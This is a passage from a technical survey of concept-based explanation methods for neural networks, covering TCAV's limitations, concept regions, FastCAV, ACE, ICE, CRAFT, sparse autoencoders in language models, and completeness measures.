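Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. This fits the network's frequent error of grading level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this would correct the grades, so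 the aneurysms are only a plausible explanation of the errors.

### Dependence on the chosen examples

A CAV may pick up features that merely accompany the concept, as in the example of daylight and sunny meadows. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that the classifiers behind CAVs had wrongly assigned to a concept. These errors suggested that the "building" classifier responded to sky and the "car" classifier to roads and buildings. A high TCAV score for "car" could therefore come partly from streets. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different image sets for the same concept produced CAVs with little similarity.

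Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of images without the concept is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues met this problem with a network they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. When they used random skin images for comparison, the classifiers for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, were only 50% to 65% accurate, which is little better than guessing. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

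Those better classifiers had another defect. The CAV for regular vascular structures was more similar to the CAV for irregular ones than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both were trained against the same comparison images. They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet the scores had looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards malignancy and many concepts giving consistent results across layers. A CAV that doesn't represent its concept can therefore produce a plausible and statistically significant score.

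A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the examples. Nicolson and colleagues made a dataset of coloured, patterned shapes, called Elements, and trained CAVs on stripes that appeared only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV scored high, while the right-hand one often did no better than random CAVs. An analyst unaware of this effect might misread the score, but it can also be used deliberately to test whether a network is sensitive to position.

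TCAV's users can inspect a CAV and improve their examples. They can measure the classifier's accuracy on images held back from training, or sort other images by their similarity to the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the CAV had picked up suits or ties. *Probing the Probes* trains a second CAV on the wrongly included images and removes the second CAV's direction from the first, which tended to make visualisations of the concept clearer. A CAV that passes these checks may still contain an associated feature that nobody thought to look for.

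### Noise from the random images

Even with a good set of concept images, each new set of random images gives a somewhat different CAV. An analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They confirmed this in experiments on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text.

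The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling, because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If a photograph's true sensitivity is almost zero, a tiny error in the CAV determines whether it counts as 1 or 0, so a more accurate CAV doesn't remove this variance. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several CAVs and averaging their scores. With *s* independent runs, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/*s*.

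Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that each CAV is then trained on fewer images and becomes noisier. They train a single CAV on everything and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each input contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation that S(x) would have if the analyst drew new examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns large negative numbers into 0, zero into 0.5 and large positive numbers into 1. If τ were 0.2 for all three zebra photographs above, they would contribute 0.98, 0.16 and 1.00, for a score of 0.71. An input with a sensitivity of zero counts as one half, so small errors no longer flip it. Another setting of the formula gives the same average as the multi-run method with about a third less variance, provided that the sensitivities are normally distributed.

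The two recommendations are compatible, because Wenkmann and Garreau's concerns the original score, while Schnoor and colleagues change the score itself. Either one makes results more repeatable, but not more accurate if the CAV is biased, because a CAV for "car" that partly measures streets will do so in every run.

### Disagreement between layers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and different layers can give opposite answers. Nicolson and colleagues trace this to the mathematics of the network. Let *f* turn the activation *a* of a lower layer into that of a higher one. For a CAV *u* in the lower layer and a CAV *v* in the higher layer to have the same effect, it must be true for every activation that

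f(a + u) = f(a) + v.

They prove that this is possible only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period *u*, which is unlikely in a real network. For example, a unit that replaces negative values with zero breaks the condition, because raising its input from 2 to 3 raises its output by 1, while raising its input from −3 to −2 leaves its output at 0.

In the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though the classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

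To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers in which a concept scored above random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, and even splits were rare. But 23% of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others.

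Nicolson and colleagues suggest that layers represent different components of a concept, so conflicting scores could each be correct for their own layer. They advise testing several layers and trusting the result more when the layers agree, but this gives no way to choose between layers that disagree. In the melanoma network, the ruler counted towards malignancy in one layer and against it in another, although the classifiers for the two layers were almost equally accurate. They drew no conclusion about the ruler's effect.

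### Entangled concepts

Concepts that occur together in the training data can have similar CAVs, so a score for one includes the influence of the other. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on data in which shapes and colours were independent and another on data in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" did too.

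They regard the score for "red" as misleading because the second network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, whatever its colour. This shows that the network can recognise these triangles without red, but it may still use red when it is present. Red is perfect evidence of a triangle in that dataset, so it could well raise the logit. The example is therefore better evidence that the CAVs overlap than that the score is wrong.

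Concepts that exclude each other are also linked. The CAV for "red" often pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so moving towards red also meant moving away from those colours.

Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to overlap, and relative CAVs are partly a response to this. Comparing the CAVs with one another before interpreting any scores also helps, because it reveals unexpected similarities. But when Nicolson and colleagues made red and triangle occur only together, the two CAVs became almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The analyst then needs artificial examples that show one concept without the other, and the network may never have learned to distinguish the two concepts.

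### Tampering with the examples

Because a small set of images defines the concept, anyone who can alter those images can alter the explanation. Brown and Kvinge slightly changed concept images to shift the activations they produced in the network. Stripes then no longer appeared important for zebras in TCAV's results. Other changes made corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs. The changes often worked on networks other than the one Brown and Kvinge had used to design them, although the strength of the effect depended on the class, concept and layer.

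An attacker needs access to the concept images, so analysts who collect their own and keep them secure are much less exposed than those who download a shared collection. The risk is greatest in an audit where the audited company supplies the examples. Brown and Kvinge call for securing the explanation process as well as the model. Wenkmann and Garreau mention a method by Soni and colleagues that adds small disturbances to the concept examples during training to make the CAV more stable.

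### Small steps and straight boundaries

A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes and then levels off. For a photograph with very clear stripes, the sensitivity would be close to zero, even if the stripes determined the prediction. A concept that matters only in combination with another, as in XOR, can likewise receive a neutral score.

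*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) addresses the problem of small steps by measuring the effect of a larger change in the concept. It moves the activations along the CAV and recomputes the prediction, without changing any weights. However, a long step may lead to an activation that no real photograph would produce, and the network's response to it may then be irrelevant to its normal behaviour.

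TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations of examples that contain the concept from those of examples that don't. Ordinary training does not force a network to arrange concepts this way, because it uses only class labels. Koh and colleagues later found that linear probes on ordinary networks predicted concepts less accurately than concept bottleneck models did.

### Concept activation regions

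*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which a layer has two entries, and the activations for tigers, lions, zebras and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the layer clearly distinguishes them.

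Their method replaces the linear classifier with one that can draw a curved boundary. It compares a new activation with the examples, giving more influence to those nearby, and assigns it to the concept if the examples with the concept outweigh those without it. The part of the activation space where this happens is the concept activation region, which may consist of several separate patches. In place of a TCAV score, they report the TCAR score:

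TCAR score = (class inputs whose activation lies in the region) / (all class inputs).

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the later layers. TCAR scores also agreed better than TCAV scores with human annotations of how many members of a class show a concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows to yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 to curvature.

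This comparison favours TCAR, which uses no gradient and measures only whether the class's activations show the concept. In the toy network, even "daylight" could have a high TCAR score for zebras. TCAV is meant to detect whether the prediction depends on the concept, so its score need not match the share of the class that shows the concept. TCAR's better correlations show that curved boundaries detect concepts more accurately, but not that TCAR is better at finding which concepts a network uses.

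Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5, but the network did not receive the grades. Linear classifiers could still identify each grade from the network's last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy, and higher grades went with higher predicted mortality. Crabbé and van der Schaar interpret this as a rediscovery of the grading system. A simpler possible explanation is that the layer preserved two scores that the network did receive, which doctors use to calculate the grade. Because the classifiers were linear, this case does not test the advantage of curved boundaries.

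### FastCAV

Training hundreds of classifiers takes a long time when a layer has hundreds of thousands of entries. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces each classifier with the direction from the average activation of the concept and random images together to the average activation of the concept images alone. If the concept images average (3, 4) and an equal number of random images average (0, 0), the overall average is (1.5, 2). Subtracting this from (3, 4) gives (1.5, 2), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

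This direction matches that of Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear method, if the two sets of activations are equal in size and normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Under further assumptions that are reasonable for very large layers, it also matches the direction found by a support vector machine, the linear classifier usually used for CAVs. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so the support for FastCAV is mainly experimental.

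FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the support vector machine, and at most 63.6 times. For EVA-02, a large image classifier with about 900,000 entries per layer, FastCAV took 6 seconds per CAV instead of 302. It separated concept images from random ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 88% for the support vector machine. For another network, RegNetY, the support vector machine had not finished after four days. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for some of their concepts.

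FastCAV is also more stable than the support vector machine. In EVA-02, repeated CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with FastCAV and 0.22 with the support vector machine, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Part of this stability comes from the method's design, because the concept images stay the same between repeats and only the overall average changes. FastCAV still has the problem of associated features, since any feature that is more common in the concept images than in the random ones shifts the average.

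The speed makes it possible to test many more layers and concepts, as is needed to address the objections to TCAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues used the faster method to track textures through the training of a ResNet-50, with 100 random sets after every pass through the data. The textures became easier to read as the network's accuracy improved, and both readability and accuracy rose abruptly when the researchers lowered the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Over the whole training run, "wave" was the easiest texture to read in the first block of layers but only the 32nd easiest in the last.

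## Finding concepts automatically (Ghorbani et al., ACE)

With TCAV, analysts can test only the concepts they think of. Someone who suspects that a network recognises basketball by the ball can collect pictures of balls and get a score, but will not find out that the players' jerseys matter more unless they also test jerseys. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), by Ghorbani and colleagues, instead takes its candidate concepts from photographs of the class.

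Ghorbani and colleagues consider "concept" hard to define precisely, so they set three requirements instead. Meaningfulness requires an example of a concept to mean something on its own, as a patch of fur does, unlike a single pixel, and to mean similar things to different people. Coherency requires the examples of a concept to look alike and to differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the network need the concept to predict the class correctly. Only importance depends on the network, so clusters of image patches could meet the other two requirements without explaining anything about it.

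### Cutting, clustering and ranking

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, using 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 50 training images from each class and divided each image three times with SLIC, a fast segmentation program. The three passes produced 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments would range from textures and colours to whole objects. This gives 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class.

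Each segment then goes through the network by itself. Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so ACE resizes the segment without keeping its proportions and pads it with grey. ACE takes the segment's activation from mixed_8, a late layer, and treats two segments as similar if their activations are close. Earlier layers were better at matching textures and colours, and later ones at matching objects, so mixed_8 was a compromise.

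The next step is k-means clustering, which places a number of centres among the activations, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters and kept only the 40 segments closest to each centre. They then removed clusters that were not typical of the class, such as one filled with grass from a single photograph. A cluster survived if it met any of three conditions:

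- its segments came from more than half of the 50 images;
- they came from more than a quarter of the images, and there were more than 50 of them;
- there were more than 100 of them.

The size limits must apply to the clusters before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments. Even if all 25 clusters are kept, the explanation uses at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments.

Finally, ACE uses the segments in each cluster as the concept images for TCAV and ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores, so the ranking has the same weaknesses as those scores.

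### What people saw in the clusters

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. They answered correctly in 99% of the questions about ACE's concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled concepts.

In the test of meaningfulness, participants chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. This is a weak test, because four similar pictures look more meaningful than four unrelated ones even if nobody can tell what they have in common. Participants also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They roughly agreed about what the pictures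 showed, but a TCAV score for "person" would mean something different from a score for "face".

### Whether the network needs the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 further images from the same classes, assigned each segment to the nearest concept, and added or removed the concepts in order of their scores. With only the five highest-scoring concepts present, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of these errors may have occurred because images with missing pieces are unlike the training data.

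In another test, Ghorbani et al. pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes, not 0.001% as the paper states. Patches of zebra skin in no particular arrangement can be enough for the network to classify an image as a zebra, which fits earlier findings that such networks rely heavily on texture.

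ACE's best-known discovery is that jerseys were the most important concept for the basketball class, ahead of the ball. When Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of the class, 48 contained a jersey. Other results were closer to what people would expect: the lettering on a police van was important but the road was not, and a carousel's lights were more important than its seats.

Some clusters were incoherent, though none ranked among the top five for any of the 100 classes. ACE also returned apparent duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents these separately. Since every ACE concept is a group of pixels, the method would miss a concept with no specific location, such as symmetry.

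### Objections to the segments

SLIC segments the image without using the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) conclude in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that ACE explains regions of the image rather than concepts inside the network. This is slightly overstated, because ACE groups the segments by the network's activations. But a pattern that the network responds to may never become a concept if SLIC always splits it.

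Boubekki and Clemmensen also object that the crops are unlike the complex images the network trained on, so its activations for them may be unusual. Inception-V3 would not have seen, for example, a small piece of fur stretched and surrounded by grey. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) also objects that the network's prediction cannot be reconstructed from ACE's clusters. ACE discards most segments and ignores how far the remaining ones are from their cluster centres, so nobody can calculate how much information the explanation has lost.

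### ICE: concepts that add up to the activation

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, does without segments. The image classifiers in question are convolutional networks, whose hidden layers keep a coarse grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. ICE puts whole images through the network and treats the list at each position as the description of one part of the image. It collects these lists in a table *V* and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

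V ≈ S P, with no negative entries in S or P.

Each row of *P* is a concept direction, and each row of *S* gives the amount of each concept at one position. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Since concepts can only add to one another, they tend to correspond to parts, such as the eyes and mouth of a dog.

In the toy zebra network, suppose a photograph's activation has 0.6 for stripes, 0.5 for grass and 0 for daylight, so the zebra logit is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.8. NMF with one direction for stripes and one for grass reproduces the activation exactly. Clustering replaces it with the nearest cluster centre. If that centre is (0.8, 0, 0), the grass component is lost and the logit becomes 2.4.

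ICE can measure such losses by running the upper part of the network on the reconstructed activation and calculating the fidelity. Zhang and colleagues did this with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, had the highest fidelity. NMF had slightly lower fidelity, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and k-means had the lowest.

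However, people found PCA's directions hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 people an image with one region highlighted and asked them to match it to one of five concepts, each shown through example images. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Guessing would give 20%.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
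| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did best for all three networks, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable. They also applied k-means to the same grid positions as NMF, so the study compares two ways of grouping activations and does not test ACE's segments. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes TreeICE, a later variant that replaces ICE's linear approximation of the network with a decision tree.

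### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and larger changes

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) also uses NMF, but on rectangular crops of the images. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so crops are closer to their training data than grey-padded segments are. CRAFT takes the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because an explanation based only on correct predictions could miss biases and errors.

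In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". A heatmap did little to explain why. The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

Late layers can merge several ideas into one concept that nobody can name. To split such a concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. In an intruder test with five crops, machine-learning experts identified the intruder 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, while non-experts did so 61% and 67% of the time. The improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

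To rank concepts, CRAFT replaces TCAV's tiny step with larger changes. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the output *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept *i* varies. For the photograph above, stripes contribute 1.8 to the logit and grass 1.0, so the indices are 0.76 and 0.24. If the output were instead the product of the two multipliers, each index would be 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of the combination.

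When Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts from the activation in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The Sobol index has an advantage in this test because it also measures the effect of reducing a concept.

They also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations. Grad-CAM is a widely used type of heatmap.

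| Task | ACE | CRAFT | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to identify | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On the husky and wolf task, participants who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answer 94% of the time, compared with 71% for ACE and 62% for no explanation. ACE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks, so concept-based explanations do not always help people more than heatmaps. On the fox task, no method beat the no-explanation baseline, and participants who had seen ACE's concepts scored considerably below it.

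### Different constraints on the same reconstruction

K-means, PCA and NMF look like unrelated techniques, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that they all solve one problem, which statisticians call dictionary learning. Given a table of activations *A*, they look for a dictionary of concept directions *V* and a table of amounts *U* that minimise the squared error of

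A ≈ U Vᵀ.

Each method adds a constraint. K-means assigns each activation exactly one concept, with a strength of 1. PCA requires the concept directions to be perpendicular, and NMF rules out negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the method now common for language models, computes the strengths with a small neural network and limits how many can be nonzero.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the first three on the last hidden layer of several networks, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The results for ResNet-50 are below, where instability measures how much the directions change when the method uses a different subset of the images.

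| Method | Relative error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (as in ACE) | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF (as in ICE and CRAFT) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise. It is nearly as accurate as PCA, its directions are far more stable, and it describes each image with fewer concepts. K-means reconstructs each activation as the centre of a group of real activations, so it rarely produces one the network would never encounter. PCA can produce negative values in layers that have none. It can also miss a concept that is present in every image, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it captures only variation. Even PCA leaves a large error, so none of the three dictionaries describes the whole activation.

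A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts, so their importance must be measured separately. This is simplest in the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum to which each concept contributes separately. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four standard attribution methods rank concepts optimally in this layer, as measured by tests that add or remove concepts.

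These contributions can also be calculated for individual images, whereas ACE scores concepts only for whole classes. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network also labelled an orange as a lemon, apparently because of the peel.

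Boubekki and Clemmensen return to k-means but cluster the network's activations at each position of the whole image, so they need neither segments nor crops. They then assign an image to the class whose clusters occur most often in it. Using the last block of a ResNet-34, this method reached 75.2% accuracy on 200 bird species, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding two earlier blocks made the concept maps more detailed but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

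### Sparse autoencoders in language models

The library *Interpreto* offers k-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders as interchangeable ways to find concepts in language models, and credits ACE for the use of k-means. Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries are much larger than ACE's 25 clusters and usually cover all kinds of text instead of a single class. The website Neuronpedia lists ready-made sparse autoencoders for several families of open models, including Gemma, Qwen and Olmo.

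A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list of amounts *z*, and a decoder, which multiplies each amount by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term penalises the total size of the amounts and pushes most of them to zero. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the *K* largest amounts. The list can be longer than the activation, because a single text involves only a few of the many possible concepts.

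There are too many features to name by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the usual solution in *Position*. A language model receives texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that don't, and proposes what the first group has in common. A language model then labels more texts by whether they have that property, and the interpretability score measures how well those labels agree with the feature's actual values. One feature named this way responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

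Peng and colleagues also review two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. In the other, covering 500 concepts, several simple methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting or fine-tuning the model worked better for making it write about them. Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks someone specifies the concept beforehand. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. ACE addresses the same problem.

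Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested concept discovery directly. Their system, HARP, needs no training. It uses a language model to search a database of 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, stored with the surrounding text. Given an unknown activation, HARP retrieves similar ones, looks for a common theme in their texts, averages the matching activations to get a direction, and subtracts that direction from the unknown activation. It then searches again with what is left to look for the next theme.

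Each method had to name five main concepts from the average activation of a passage, without seeing the passage. The passages were summaries of US bills and short Wikipedia paragraphs, and another language model judged how many of the main concepts each list covered. HARP covered 1.9 times as many as a sparse autoencoder and 1.6 times as many as an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Between 24% and 31% of the oracle's concepts were near-duplicates, compared with less than about 10% for the other two methods.

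The result weakens the argument that sparse autoencoders excel at discovery, but the comparison was not quite even. HARP's database initially contained too little legal text to describe the bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added more. They see being able to do this as an advantage of the method, since a sparse autoencoder would need retraining. The judge also checked only whether the concepts matched the passage, so the test doesn't show whether Gemma uses them.

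### Whether the discovered features are real

For real networks, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check a dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) therefore uses artificial activations, each the sum of a few directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in practice, four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. A dictionary can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong concepts, so the reconstruction errors of ICE and CRAFT are also limited evidence that their concepts are the right ones.

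Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while holding some components at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When used to edit specific facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The usual scores evidently can't distinguish a well-learned dictionary from a largely random one. However, one type of baseline was less random than it sounds. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, so training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length.

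Smaller dictionaries have done well in some comparisons. The method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), an alternative to clustering, found 399 concepts in a Qwen model classifying news articles, compared with 1,834 for a sparse autoencoder. On a measure of faithfulness based on changes in the model's confidence, it scored 0.444 against the autoencoder's 0.338, and on another dataset 0.296 against 0.058. But the comparison used only the autoencoder's strongest feature, although such features are meant to work in combination. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with human annotations and with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. Dictionaries of moderate size matched human concepts best.

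Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain how to avoid an error when editing features to find out whether a model uses them. If one replaces the activation *h* with a reconstruction from the edited amounts *z′*, the output also changes because of everything the dictionary failed to capture. Adding only the difference avoids this:

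h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where *D* contains the dictionary's directions. If *z′* equals *z*, the activation stays exactly as it was.

Even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who studied a direction that combined two components. The first varied with the concept but did not affect the output, and the second affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction carried the signal from the first component to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

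## Measuring whether a set of concepts is enough (Yeh et al., ConceptSHAP)

Neither TCAV nor ACE measures how much of a prediction its concepts explain together. Ten concepts could each have a high TCAV score and still leave most of a prediction unexplained, because each score measures the network's response to only one concept. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) define a measure for this, called completeness, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It rates a set of concepts by how much of the network's accuracy the set can recover. They also give a method for learning a set with high completeness, and a measure called ConceptSHAP that divides the completeness score among the concepts.

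### A prediction that needs every concept

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes XOR. Its inputs are binary features, each on half the time, independently of the others. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of features are on and 0 otherwise. Each feature counts as a concept.

Suppose there are ten features and an analyst knows nine of them. If five of the nine are on, the answer is 1 when the tenth feature is off and 0 when it is on. Both cases are equally likely, so the analyst can only guess. The nine concepts have a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1. Testing the concepts one at a time would not reveal this, because no single concept helps predict the answer even though all ten are needed.

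### From concept scores back to a prediction

As in TCAV, a concept is a direction in a layer's activations, and the analyst can find it by any method. Yeh and colleagues divide each input into parts, such as patches of a photograph or runs of ten words in a text. For example, a late layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions, each of which holds 512 numbers and corresponds to a patch of 164 × 164 pixels.

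To get the concept scores, Yeh et al. scale each part's activation to length 1, multiply it by each concept vector entry by entry, and add up the products. A large total means the part is close to the concept. They set totals below a threshold to zero, because a low total means only that the part isn't close to the concept. They then scale the totals for each part to length 1. With ten concepts, a photograph in VGG-16 has 490 concept scores, *v*(*x*), instead of 25,088 activation values.

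The upper part of the network, *g*, expects an activation and can't use these scores directly. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small network, *r*, to turn the concept scores back into an activation, and then run the unchanged *g* on it. In their experiments, *r* has two layers and 500 hidden units. The definition of completeness is

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random).

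Here A_network is the network's ordinary accuracy, and A_concepts is the accuracy of *g*(*r*(*v*(*x*))) with the best possible *r*. A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and subtracting it makes a useless set score 0. Suppose a network with two classes is 90% accurate, the concept scores give 85%, and guessing gives 50%. The completeness is (85 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.875, whereas 85 / 90 without the subtraction would be 0.94.

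Yeh and colleagues keep *g* instead of training an entirely new classifier on the concept scores, so the result depends on the network under study. This also takes less computation because only *r* needs training.

Kůr and colleagues point out that completeness differs from fidelity because it compares predictions with the true labels. It can be 1 even if the network and the predictions made from the concept scores are wrong on different photographs. The mapping *r* is also trained on the true labels, so it could in principle correct some of the network's mistakes and push completeness above 1.

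For a single yes-or-no concept and a network with two possible answers, the calculation is simple. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the best accuracy in recovering the network's answers is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where the answer *f*(*x*) and the concept *c*(*x*) are each +1 or −1, and the sum covers both values ℓ of the concept. Suppose half the photographs contain stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 80% of the striped ones and 10% of the others. The averages are 0.6 and −0.8, so the formula gives 0.85. One gets the same result by always guessing the more common answer, which is right for 80% of the striped photographs and 90% of the rest.

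The formula contains only the concept and the network's answers, so daylight would score well if most zebra photographs were taken in daylight, even though the toy zebra network from the first section ignores it.

Researchers can also measure the completeness of concepts that people have named. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of language models that classify restaurant reviews, did this for the set of ambiance, food, service and noise, and found a completeness above 0.9 for every model. In their 2022 review of concept explanations, Yeh and colleagues suggest labeling more concepts if the named ones score too low.

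### Learning a complete set

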